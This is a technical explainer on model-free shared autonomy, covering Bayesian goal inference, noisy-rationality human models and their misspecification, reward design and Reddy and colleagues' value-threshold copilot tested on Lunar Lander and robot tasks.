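# Model-free shared autonomy without an explicit goal space or human model

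## Assisting an operator whose goal the machine cannot see

In shared autonomy, a person and a software assistant control one machine together. The person steers a wheelchair, robot arm, prosthetic hand or drone, and the assistant corrects some of the commands before they reach the motors. Reddy (2018), in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, traces the idea to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949. Operating a machine remotely is still hard. Reddy cites a review of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, that ranked operator errors as the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance.

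The video game Lunar Lander, a common test bed, illustrates the difficulty on a small scale. The player lands a spacecraft using two side thrusters and a main engine. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) altered the game so that the landing site moves to a random horizontal position at the start of each attempt. The player, called the *pilot*, gives commands and knows the goal, which two flags mark on the player's screen. A program can stand in for a human pilot. The assistant, called the *copilot*, receives the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, plus a contact signal from each leg, but no information about the flags. Human pilots know where to go but tip over and crash. A copilot flying alone in simulation crashed in only 16% of attempts, but it landed at the site in under 3% of them because it could not tell where the site was.

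Although the pilot could announce the site, the copilot has to work from ordinary steering commands because many tasks have a continuum of goals (where exactly to set down a cup, how large a bite to cut). *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) also cites earlier findings that explicit goal-setting makes for poor collaboration.

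### The goal as a hidden part of the state

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act from reward, supplies the vocabulary. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as the craft's position and speed. An *action* $a$ is what the craft does next; Lunar Lander has six, since the steering can go left, right or off while the main engine is on or off. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state. A *reward* $r$ is a number that scores each step, high for a good landing and low for a crash. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it now and following the policy afterwards:

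$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cutting the engine during a fast descent brings no immediate penalty, but it has a low Q-value because a crash follows two seconds later.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) treated shared autonomy as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. They added the goal $g$ to the state, making it the pair $(s,g)$. The copilot observes $s$ but not $g$. It also observes the pilot's command $a^h$, which is noisy evidence of the goal because a pilot who wants the left-hand site will usually steer left. The copilot keeps a probability $b(g)$ for every candidate goal (its *belief*),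 updates it after each command, and picks an action that does well given the belief.

Computing the best action exactly is intractable, so Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell score each action by its average over goals:

$$Q(b,a,a^h)=\sum_{g} b(g)\,Q_g(s,a,a^h)$$

Here $Q_g$ is the value of the action if $g$ were the goal. (Their version minimizes costs rather than maximizing rewards, which changes only the sign.) The shortcut treats the goal as if it will be revealed one step later. It lets a copilot help before it has settled on a goal, because slowing the descent and levelling the craft have high value whichever site the pilot wants. In a feeding task with a robot arm, Javdani and colleagues found that a system that waited for a confident prediction assisted only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. With averaging, people finished sooner and used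 the joystick less. In the 2015 study, on grasping, however, users leaned towards the simpler predict-first system, which left them more control.

The formulation assumes that the dynamics, the *goal space*, and a *human model* are known. The goal space is the designer's representation of the set of goals the pilot might have. The human model $\pi_h(a^h \mid s,g)$ gives the probability of each command in each situation for each goal. The 2017 paper also states two smaller assumptions, that the goal stays fixed during an attempt and that the pilot chooses commands as though no copilot were there.

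### Noisy rationality

The usual human model is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. People choose better actions exponentially more often, and their mistakes are random:

$$\pi_h(a^h \mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a^h)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q_g(s,a^h)$ is now the value of the command to a pilot flying unaided towards $g$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the pilot is. At $\beta=0$ every command is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the pilot almost always picks the best one. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to mathematical psychology. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of an option is its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all the options. The formula follows if desirability grows exponentially with reward.

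Bayes' rule then turns commands into belief. After each command the copilot multiplies the old probability of every goal by the probability of that command under that goal, and rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b_{t+1}(g)=\frac{\pi_h(a^h_t \mid s_t,g)\,b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'\in\mathcal{G}}\pi_h(a^h_t \mid s_t,g')\,b_t(g')}$$

This line relies on all three assumptions. The sum runs over the goal space $\mathcal{G}$, the likelihoods come from the human model, and the Q-values inside the human model depend on the dynamics. If the copilot infers the goal from the craft's motion instead of the pilot's commands, its own steering counts as evidence for whichever goal it already rates most probable. Javdani and colleagues therefore compute the likelihood from the pilot's inputs alone.

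These ideas are still in use. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes the same recursive update in what it calls the standard pipeline, though it derives the likelihoods from how closely the person's input resembles the robot's own action for each goal. Outside robotics, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training language models from human preferences, describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decisions. It also criticizes the use of a fixed $\beta$, which treats every departure from the best choice as random noise when some are systematic.

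### A pilot who errs in one direction

A small calculation shows why that complaint matters. Suppose there are two sites, left and right, equally likely at the start. Under the human model a "left" command has probability 0.8 if the goal is the left site and 0.2 if it is the right one. Each left command therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the left site by four. The pilot wants the right site but has a systematic leftward error, perhaps from misjudging how far the craft drifts after a thruster fires, and sends five left commands in a row. The belief in the left site climbs from 50% to 80%, then 94.1%, 98.5% and 99.6%, and after the fifth command it stands at

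$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5+0.2^5}=\frac{1024}{1025}\approx 99.9\%$$

The copilot is now all but certain of the wrong site, and it steers there.

The calculation is correct, but its input probabilities are wrong for this pilot. Under the model, a pilot aiming right would send five left commands about once in 3,000 tries, but this pilot does it routinely. Assuming a sloppier pilot only delays the error. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the belief reaches the same 99.9% after seventeen left commands. A model that fits the pilot would help. If the designer knew that this pilot sends "left" 90% of the time when aiming right and 95% when aiming left, the same five commands would move the belief from 50% to about 57%, which roughly matches the evidence they provide.

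*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) attributes the problem to treating a person's errors as independent. Under noisy rationality, once the state and the goal are fixed, past actions carry no information about the next one. In the paper's example, a commuter has taken the longer route to work four days running, and the model still predicts the shorter route on day five, even though real people repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan assign probabilities to whole policies rather than single journeys, so a habit seen once becomes easier to predict the next time.

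Lunar Lander players make systematic errors. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, found that 12 players flew as though gravity were weaker than it is. The game physics that best explained their commands ran slower than the real game. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, saw the same error in 10 players with an off-centre landing pad, who tended to hit the ground before they had moved far enough sideways. A copilot that assumes noisy rationality would mistake such a flight for an attempt to reach a pad nearer the middle.

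The formula can make wrong predictions even when nobody is making a mistake. Bobu and colleagues asked people to choose a route around an obstacle, with one good route on the left and three near-identical good ones on the right. Because the formula counts each route as a separate option, it predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did.

It is less settled how much damage this kind of mismatch (*misspecification*) does in general. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour and tried to recover the person's reward from it. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Hong and colleagues proved that, for continuous actions, they can always construct a demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but causes a large error in the inferred reward.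 This construction is adversarial, though, because it places the deviation exactly on the actions in the data. They also proved that if both the real and the assumed behaviour satisfy a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity in the reward parameters), the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average divergence between the two. In their experiments, including one with a policy imitating real players, the error shrank steadily as the human model improved.

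That is a decent argument for repairing the human model instead of discarding it. It applies less well to the pilot in the example, whose commands are so far from the model's that a bound proportional to the mismatch guarantees little.

### A goal that is not on the list

The goal space can also be wrong. Suppose the pilot is flying to a third site that nobody listed, and each command along the way has probability 2% if the goal is the left site and 1% if it is the right. Neither goal explains the flight, but the update only compares the listed goals with each other, and rescaling makes their probabilities add up to 1. Each command doubles the odds for the left site, so ten commands again bring the belief in that site to 99.9%.

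Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, reproduced this failure on a simulated robot arm with two listed goals. When the arm followed an ideal path to a third, unlisted goal, the probability assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A rule that divides control according to this probability would have left the user with none.

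Instead of treating $\beta$ as a constant, Zurek and colleagues estimate it separately for each goal, from how far the user's path so far strays from the best path to that goal. If $\beta$ is low even for the most likely goal, the list probably lacks the right one, and the system gives the user full control. In a study with 11 people, this method took less effort and gave smaller errors on unlisted tasks than a standard blending system. It did about as well as no assistance, because it effectively gives none on an unlisted task until the user demonstrates it. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very erratic operator heading for a listed goal can look just like a competent one heading for an unlisted goal.

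More recent systems try to avoid a fixed list of goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large language model reads a description of the scene and proposes new candidate goals during the task. If someone has just opened an oven, for example, it may add "put food in the oven". In a study with 12 participants, the method reduced the time people spent steering the arm themselves. It still relies on a human model, because it keeps the Bayesian update, which needs a rule for how likely each command is under each goal. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a vision-only system by Belsare and colleagues that also works without a closed set of targets. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), however, still assumes a finite set of goals that includes the operator's own.

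### Two senses of "model-free"

The alternative is to drop these assumptions and learn the assistance directly. This is usually called *model-free* shared autonomy, but the term is ambiguous. In reinforcement learning generally, "model-free" means learning from experience without a model of the dynamics. The program learns which actions turned out well, but never predicts where the craft will go. In shared autonomy, the term often also means that the copilot has no model of the human.

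Reddy and colleagues describe one version of their copilot that is model-free only in the sense that it has no dynamics model. It still has a goal list and a human model, and it infers the goal by Bayes' rule. Conversely, some driver-assistance systems rely on a detailed model of the road and the surrounding cars but do not predict where the driver is going. They make the smallest correction that keeps the driver safe.

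| Setting | Dynamics | Goal space | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formulation (Javdani and colleagues) | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Reddy and colleagues, known user policy | Not assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Reddy and colleagues, known goal space | Not assumed | Assumed | Not assumed; a network learns to predict the goal from the user's past commands |
| Reddy and colleagues, minimal assumptions | Not assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed |

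The last row is the learned alternative, in which the copilot is a neural network that takes the state and the pilot's raw command as input. It outputs a value for each possible action or, in later designs, a correction to add to the command. It learns by trial and error from a reward that combines generally good flying with whether the attempt achieved what the pilot wanted. It never computes the probability that the pilot wants the left site. If this pilot's left commands tend to precede successful landings on the right, the network can learn that relation, whatever its cause. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) still uses the decision process with a hidden goal and trains a correcting copilot without access to the dynamics, the goal space or the pilot's policy.

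If a pilot sends identical commands for both sites, neither approach can determine from those commands which site the pilot wants. Even without explicit assumptions, what the copilot has learned reflects the pilots and tasks it trained on, and Fu and colleagues object that this kind of assistance may struggle with tasks outside that experience. It is also harder to interpret. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes probabilistic goal inference as easy to interpret but heavily dependent on accurate models and priors. An engineer can read the 99.9% in the example above and see which site the copilot has settled on, whereas a network that maps commands straight to actions has no such number to inspect.

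## Deciding what the copilot observes and what it is rewarded for

To train the copilot with ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer must specify what it observes at each step and what reward it receives. Without a goal list or a human model, the copilot can learn what the pilot wants only from these observations and rewards.

### The pilot as part of the environment

Reddy and colleagues append the pilot's current command to the sensor reading:

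$$\tilde s_t=[\,s_t,\;a^h_t\,]$$

In Lunar Lander, the copilot therefore receives the eight numbers that describe the craft, followed by the pilot's command. The network processes the command like another sensor reading, and the pilot is part of the copilot's environment, along with gravity and the terrain.

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, write out how this enlarged environment moves from one step to the next:

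$$\tilde T(\tilde s' \mid \tilde s, a)=T(s' \mid s,a)\;\pi_h(a^{h\prime} \mid s')$$

The first factor is the physics, which takes the craft to a new state $s'$. The second is the pilot, who looks at $s'$ and sends the next command $a^{h\prime}$. The designer knows neither factor and does not need to. In Q-learning, the method Reddy and colleagues use, the copilot nudges its estimate $Q(\tilde s,a)$ after a step towards the target

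$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\tilde s',a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The new state $\tilde s'$ already contains the command that the pilot really sent, so nobody has to predict it. A Bayesian copilot needs a formula for $\pi_h$, whereas this one only needs samples from it.

The pilot's commands also depend on the goal, which the transition formula leaves out. The goal is still hidden, so the problem remains partially observable.

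### How a network can decode a goal that nobody defined

Suppose a pilot has the controls backwards and wants to land at one of two equally likely sites. When the pilot wants the right site, 80% of the commands are "left", and when the pilot wants the left site, only 20% are. To keep the arithmetic simple, the copilot sees one command, chooses once which way to steer, and receives a reward of 1 if the craft lands where the pilot wanted and 0 otherwise.

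In 1,000 training attempts, about 500 are for each site. The command "left" appears in 400 of the right-site attempts and in 100 of the left-site attempts. At first the copilot steers at random, but whenever it has received "left" and steers right, four attempts in five earn the reward. Its estimates settle at

$$Q(\text{"left"},\,\text{steer right})=\tfrac{400}{500}=0.8,\qquad Q(\text{"left"},\,\text{steer left})=\tfrac{100}{500}=0.2$$

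and it learns to steer right when the pilot commands left. Bayes' rule would give the same 0.8 as the probability of the right site, provided somebody had supplied the correct likelihoods. The network reaches the number as an average reward, with no list of sites and no likelihoods.

In a real attempt, the reward arrives after hundreds of steps, and the update rule propagates it back to earlier states. States just above the intended site gain high values first, then the states that lead to them. Eventually the value of an early steering decision reflects the landings that tend to follow it.

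Reddy and colleagues tested this with a simulated pilot that fires the side thruster towards the site but ignores gravity and never uses the main engine. The pilot crashed every time when flying alone. It landed successfully in 2% of 100 test attempts with a copilot that had trained without any pilot, and in 46% with a copilot that had trained alongside it. Only the second copilot had a chance to learn what the thruster commands reveal about the site. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same paper's main comparison reports a success rate of only 6% for the second pairing.

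### Changing pilots and missing memory

The pilot's policy is part of the transition, so a pilot who changes behaviour changes the copilot's environment. Suppose the backwards pilot notices the mistake and starts sending "left" 80% of the time for the left site. The copilot still steers right on "left", and success falls from 80% to 20% until the copilot has trained further. A copilot that assumed noisy rationality would have improved, because the commands now usually point to the intended site. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, by Sha and colleagues, assumes in training that people behave the same way with and without the copilot, and lists this as a limitation because real users may adapt.

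A copilot that observes only the current command also can't use earlier ones. If a pilot's commands point to the correct side of the screen, left or right, 60% of the time, one "left" command makes the left site 60% likely, and ten in a row make it 98% likely. A memoryless copilot observes only the latest of those ten commands, so it can't identify the correct site from commands alone with more than 60% accuracy.

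Even so, Reddy and colleagues found that a memoryless network worked better on their tasks than one that took past commands into account. They do not explain why. One plausible reason is that the craft's motion reflects some of the past commands, since a lander already drifting left has probably received several left commands. The pilot also watches the screen and keeps correcting, which constantly gives the copilot new evidence. Neither reason applies to a task in which the right action depends on something that happened a minute ago and left no trace in the sensor readings. Reddy and colleagues write that inferring intent will in general require memory, and suggest feeding in several past observations or using a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from step to step. Fu and colleagues raise a related objection, that copilots of this kind correct individual actions well but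 do not plan over a sequence of subtasks.

Most later designs give the copilot some memory again. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gave its Lunar Lander copilot the pilot's last 20 commands. Sha and colleagues define their copilot as a function of the current state and command, but the network they trained is recurrent. Its 35 inputs describe the gripper's pose and motion, its position relative to the two parts being assembled, the pilot's command, and the copilot's own previous correction.

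Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, instead summarize the past as a Bayesian belief over goals. They feed the full belief to the network, which learns from it how strongly to assist. They report success rates 6.3% higher than those of earlier methods, and their baselines include a copilot of Reddy and colleagues' type. Their method again requires a list of goals and the assumption that the user is noisily rational, although further training can adjust the inference.

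### Splitting the reward

The calculation with the backwards pilot relied on a reward that depended on where the pilot wanted to land. Somebody or something has to supply that reward. Reddy and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$R(s,a,s')=R_{\text{general}}(s,a,s')+R_{\text{feedback}}(s,a,s')$$

$R_{\text{general}}$ is the *goal-agnostic reward*. It scores what is good under any goal, such as not crashing, using a formula that the designer writes and a computer can evaluate at every step. $R_{\text{feedback}}$ is the *task feedback*, which depends on the pilot's own goal. The designer does not know its formula, but the copilot receives its value, typically as one signal at the end of an attempt. In Lunar Lander, an attempt can last 1,000 steps, so this signal gives little information about which step was at fault. The goal-agnostic reward helps because it is available at every step, and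 the copilot can train on it before any pilot is involved.

In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) train the copilot without task feedback. Sha and colleagues still use a success signal, but it comes from a simulator.

| System and task | Goal-agnostic terms | Goal-dependent signal | Who supplies that signal, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Penalties for speed and tilt | Large reward for landing at the intended site; large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen | The game, at the end of each attempt |
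| Reddy and colleagues, real quadrotor | Penalty for distance from the landing pad | Large reward for landing on the pad with the camera facing the right object; large penalty for a crash | Motion tracking checks the landing and the experimenter judges the camera with a button press, at the end of each attempt |
| Schaff and Walter, Lunar Lander | Penalties for crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel; extra terms favouring low speed and an upright craft | None | Nobody |
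| Schaff and Walter, simulated drone | Penalties for crashing and leaving the area; extra terms favouring low speed and level flight | None | Nobody |
| Sha and colleagues, robot-arm assembly | Penalties for large or abrupt corrections, a tilted gripper, contact force, and dropping the part or running out of time; small bonus for holding the part over the assembly axis | Bonus the first time the part is correctly in place | The simulator, at most once per attempt |

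In principle, the pilot presses a button to report whether an attempt succeeded, but in Reddy and colleagues' experiments the game or the experimenter supplied this signal. These experiments therefore do not show how well a copilot learns from pilots who forget to press the button or judge inconsistently. Schaff and Walter object that asking for feedback after every attempt may be tiring or infeasible. Sha and colleagues avoid this burden by training entirely in simulation, but the designer must then write a success test for each task. For gears and pegs, the part must come within 2.5 millimetres of its final position, and a nut must also turn through 180 degrees.

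A success bonus helps only if some training episodes succeed. Sha and colleagues trained a second copilot on the same reward but with a different simulated pilot, and it settled into behaviour that collected the goal-agnostic reward terms and little else. On nut threading, it made almost no progress with any of the five simulated pilots they tested.

### Why goal-agnostic reward needs a counterweight

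A copilot that only maximizes $R_{\text{general}}$ can score well by cancelling every command. Schaff and Walter give the example of a car that avoids all collisions by standing still. The equivalent in Lunar Lander is hovering. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and hovering until time runs out loses 5 points for fuel. If the copilot passes most commands through and the pilot still crashes in 10% of attempts, the average crash penalty is 10 points per attempt, so hovering scores better even though the craft never lands.

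Task feedback removes the attraction, because a hovering craft never earns the landing reward. Schaff and Walter, who have no such feedback, turn $R_{\text{general}}$ into a constraint instead. Their copilot adds a correction $a_r$ to the pilot's command, and they look for the copilot that makes the smallest corrections while keeping the expected total of $R_{\text{general}}$, written $J$, above a threshold $d$:

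$$\min_{\pi_r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_r)>d$$

With $d=-12$ in the example (ignoring fuel in normal flight), the copilot that passes most commands through meets the constraint, and it beats hovering because its corrections are smaller. With $d=-6$, that copilot no longer meets the constraint, so a copilot has to override the pilot more. How much freedom the pilot keeps therefore depends on the designer's choice of $d$. Tan and colleagues criticize the method because choosing a good threshold takes a deep understanding of both the environment and the user.

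The constraint did not always prevent the problem. On the simulated drone, one of Schaff and Walter's copilots trained with a pilot that was slow to change its commands. With that same pilot, it cut the crash rate from 23.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut the success rate from 67.6% to 6.0%. The average reward still rose from −24 to −0.3, so anyone looking only at reward would have thought training had gone very well. In their drone study with 16 people, a different copilot improved success overall, but participants commonly noticed it overriding them to stabilize the drone until time ran out.

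In return, the copilot can be reused for different goals. Schaff and Walter had not trained their Lunar Lander copilot on a particular goal, so they could give the same copilot to 16 people for both landing and flying to a floating target. It raised success rates on both tasks.

However, a reward is goal-agnostic only relative to a set of goals. The quadrotor's penalty for distance from the pad assumes that every pilot wants to land there and that only the camera direction is in doubt. Sha and colleagues' alignment bonus assumes that the operator wants to assemble the part, so it would reward the wrong behaviour if the operator wanted to put the part back on the table. Even a speed penalty favours some pilots' preferences over others'. Some of Reddy and colleagues' participants found that the copilot stabilized the craft too aggressively, which made the descent slow.

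### Rewarding the pilot's influence

Another substitute for task feedback is *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly the pilot's actions influence which states come next. Du and colleagues add a weighted empowerment bonus to the ordinary reward. They approximate empowerment by simulating ten random flights from the current state and measuring how widely the end points spread, which is quick but requires a simulator. In a Lunar Lander study with 20 people, the bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, although this copilot was still rewarded for landing at the right site. When the weight was too high, the copilot hovered and prevented landing, presumably because a landed craft can no longer reach many other states. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), dropped the task reward and learned to estimate empowerment from experience.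 In tests with only simulated people, their assistant outperformed Du and colleagues' method on harder grid puzzles and in a cooperative cooking game. Their proof that empowerment serves a person's goals assumes noisy rationality, so the guarantee depends on a human model even though training does not. They also warn that empowerment can work against any goal that closes off other options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), found that assistants trained to empower one simulated user reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions.

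## The value-threshold method for discrete commands

The copilot of Reddy and colleagues learns a value for every action. It discards every action that is much worse than the best, then executes the remaining action most similar to the pilot's command. An ordinary reinforcement learning program would instead execute the action with the highest value. The value-threshold method suits controls with a short list of settings, such as the six actions in Lunar Lander.

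### Why the copilot does not take the best action

People steer by watching what their commands do. A pilot taps the left thruster, sees the craft drift, judges whether the drift is enough, and taps again or stops. If the copilot replaces most of the taps, the craft's movements have little to do with the keys. Reddy and colleagues argue that a system which consistently ignores a person's input can make that input worse, because people rely on this feedback for real-time control. The copilot would also perform worse, since the commands are its only evidence of the landing site, and a pilot who holds down the left key just to check whether it still works reveals little about the goal.

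Always taking the best action would also gain very little in many situations. Suppose levelling the craft has a value of 10.0 and the pilot's left thrust 9.9. A copilot that always takes the best action overrides the pilot for a gain of 0.1, which may be smaller than the error in the network's estimates.

### Training around a human pilot

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn the value of the best behaviour from actions selected by another rule. The copilot needs this property because many of the actions it executes are the pilot's. On-policy methods learn from data generated by their own current policy. Reddy and colleagues point out that popular on-policy methods, such as trust region policy optimization, do not guarantee how often they will ignore the user and tend to need more data.

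At each step of an attempt, the copilot reads the sensors and the pilot's command, computes the value of each action, applies the selection rule and executes the chosen action. It then stores a record $(\tilde s_t, a_t, r_t, \tilde s_{t+1})$ in a *replay memory*. The record includes both the pilot's command, which is part of $\tilde s_t$, and the action the craft took, $a_t$, which may differ from the command. Lunar Lander has six possible commands and six possible actions, so the network estimates 36 values for each state of the craft. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

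The program trains the network after each attempt ends. It repeatedly draws a random batch of records from the memory and adjusts the network to fit them. It can use each record many times, which matters when a person had to fly the craft to produce it. The standard deep Q-network algorithm adjusts the network after every step, but Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames per second, and updates within the 20 milliseconds available per step can make the controls lag. Reddy and colleagues therefore use a variant called neural fitted Q-iteration, which postpones all updates until the attempt ends. This also keeps the copilot's learned values from changing during a flight.

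The updates use a modified target. The simple target given earlier takes the highest of several estimated values, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both really worth 5, but the network currently estimates 7 and 4. The simple target would use the 7. *Double Q-learning* separates choosing the action from valuing it:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{target}}\Big(\tilde s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(\tilde s',a')\Big)$$

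The current network $Q$ picks the action, and an older copy, $Q_{\text{target}}$, supplies that action's value for the target. The program refreshes the copy at regular intervals. An inflated best value would be especially harmful here, because the selection rule compares every command's value with it.

When the pilot is still learning, replay keeps training the network on the pilot's old habits. Each record includes the command that the pilot sent next, and old records stay in use until newer ones replace them. Reddy and colleagues expect users to adapt to the copilot but leave open how training should account for that adaptation.

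### The selection rule

Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest Q-value in the current situation. The rule first subtracts the lowest Q-value from all of them:

$$Q'(\tilde s,a)=Q(\tilde s,a)-\min_{a'}Q(\tilde s,a')$$

It then keeps the actions that satisfy

$$Q'(\tilde s,a)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,Q'(\tilde s,a^*)$$

The *pilot tolerance* $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The copilot executes the kept action with the highest similarity $f(a,a^h)$ to the pilot's command. In Lunar Lander, an action has two parts, steering and main engine, and $f$ counts how many of them match the command. If the command itself was kept, both parts match and the copilot executes it.

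At $\alpha=1$ the rule keeps every action, so the pilot flies unaided. At $\alpha=0$ it keeps only the highest-valued action, so the copilot makes every decision. The copilot still observes the pilot's commands, so the pilot can influence the flight by changing the values the copilot assigns to actions.

Suppose that only four actions are available and that the pilot commands "left, engine off".

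| Action | Q-value | Q-value minus the lowest | Parts matching the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Left, engine on | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Left, engine off (the command) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Right, engine off | −2 | 0 | 1 |

With $\alpha=0.5$, an action needs a shifted value of at least $0.5\times 12=6$. The user's command has a shifted value of only 5, so the copilot rejects it. Two actions meet the threshold, and the copilot executes "left, engine on" because it is more similar to the command, even though the other has a higher value. The craft still moves left, but the main engine now slows its fall. With $\alpha=0.6$, the threshold drops to 4.8 and the copilot executes the command unchanged.

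Now change the value of the worst action from −2 to −20. The shifted values become 30, 28, 23 and 0, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the threshold is 15. The command has 23, so the copilot allows it, although neither the command nor the best action has changed in value. Rearranging the condition shows why:

$$Q(\tilde s,a^*)-Q(\tilde s,a)\;\le\;\alpha\,\Big[Q(\tilde s,a^*)-\min_{a'}Q(\tilde s,a')\Big]$$

The left side is the loss from taking action $a$ instead of the best one. The right side is a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the best and worst actions. The pilot's command loses 7 points throughout the example, while the rule allows a loss of up to 6 in the first case, 7.2 in the second and 15 in the third.

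The subtraction is needed because Q-values can be negative. If the best action were worth −10 and the next −12, an unshifted threshold at $\alpha=0.5$ would be −5, and no action would reach it. The shifted rule also doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the Q-values, so doubling them all or adding 100 to each doesn't change which actions pass.

### What a relative threshold does in practice

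Because the tolerance is a share of the gap, the copilot is lenient when one of the actions would be disastrous and strict when all of them are about equally good. With values of 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7 and $\alpha=0.5$, it tolerates a loss of only 0.15, so it rejects a command with a value of 9.8. At any $\alpha$ below 1, it rejects the lowest-valued action, however small the difference. An action in Lunar Lander lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the values are probably often close together. When they are, errors in the network's estimates can determine which commands the copilot accepts.

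The lowest value is also hard to learn accurately. Once the network ranks an action last in some situation, the rule stops executing it there, so training gets no new direct evidence about whether the ranking is right. The difference between −2 and −20 in the example could be an estimation error for an action the copilot never takes.

The copilot also applies the rule to one step at a time. A Q-value estimates the return from an action followed by good choices, but a pilot with a steady bias repeats the same mistake. If each command lowers the expected return by 1 point and the copilot accepts all 50 commands in a second, the total loss for that second is about 50 points, ignoring discounting. The copilot may intervene later, once the drift has made the same command more harmful, but by then the drift is harder to correct.

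The same rule selects actions during training, which Reddy and colleagues give as a reason learning can start well. They write that if $\alpha$ is large enough and the pilot is fairly good, the team initially flies at least as well as the pilot alone, whereas an ordinary learner begins by acting at random. It is not obvious how large $\alpha$ must be. If an untrained network's six action values were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the rule at $\alpha=0.6$ would still override about 43% of commands. In the studies with people, the copilot had trained in simulation before anyone flew with it.

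### Results with simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated pilots. They trained a near-optimal pilot with access to the landing site's location, then impaired it in two ways. The *lagging pilot* repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, so it can choose a new action only about every seven steps, or 0.13 seconds. The *noisy pilot* takes a random action 30% of the time. They also tested the thruster-only pilot from the previous section.

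| Pilot | α | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | 0.8 | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Thruster-only | 0.2 | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| No pilot | 0 | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |
| Near-optimal, unimpaired | – | 72% | – | 3% | – |

The figures with a copilot are averages over the last 100 attempts of each of ten training runs. The lagging pilot and its copilot did much better together than either did alone, but their landing rate of 29% was still far below the unimpaired pilot's 72%.

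Most of the improvement came from avoiding crashes. With the copilot, the lagging pilot's crash rate fell by 56 percentage points, but its success rate rose by only 14. The share of attempts that ended in neither a crash nor a success grew from 10% to about 53% for the lagging pilot and from 15% to 60% for the noisy pilot. These attempts presumably include landings in the wrong place and flights that ran out of time. Whether this is good assistance depends on the task. A drone pilot benefits greatly from landing intact in the wrong field instead of crashing, but a wheelchair user who avoids a collision and never reaches the door benefits less.

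In a separate set of runs, Reddy and colleagues reshaped the task feedback to help the thruster-only pilot, then tried different values of the tolerance $\alpha$. The best value was about 0.5 for the lagging and noisy pilots and 0 for the thruster-only pilot.

This difference makes sense because the goal can influence the flight either when the network decodes it from the commands or when the selection rule lets the commands through. The thruster-only pilot depends on decoding, since its commands indicate the direction of the site but would crash the craft if followed literally. The lagging pilot's commands are mostly sound, so letting them through helps a lot. In a separate test, a copilot trained without a pilot helped the lagging pilot about as much as one trained with it (29% and 31% success, respectively). At least for this pilot, most of the benefit seems to come from the selection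 rule and the copilot's general ability to fly.

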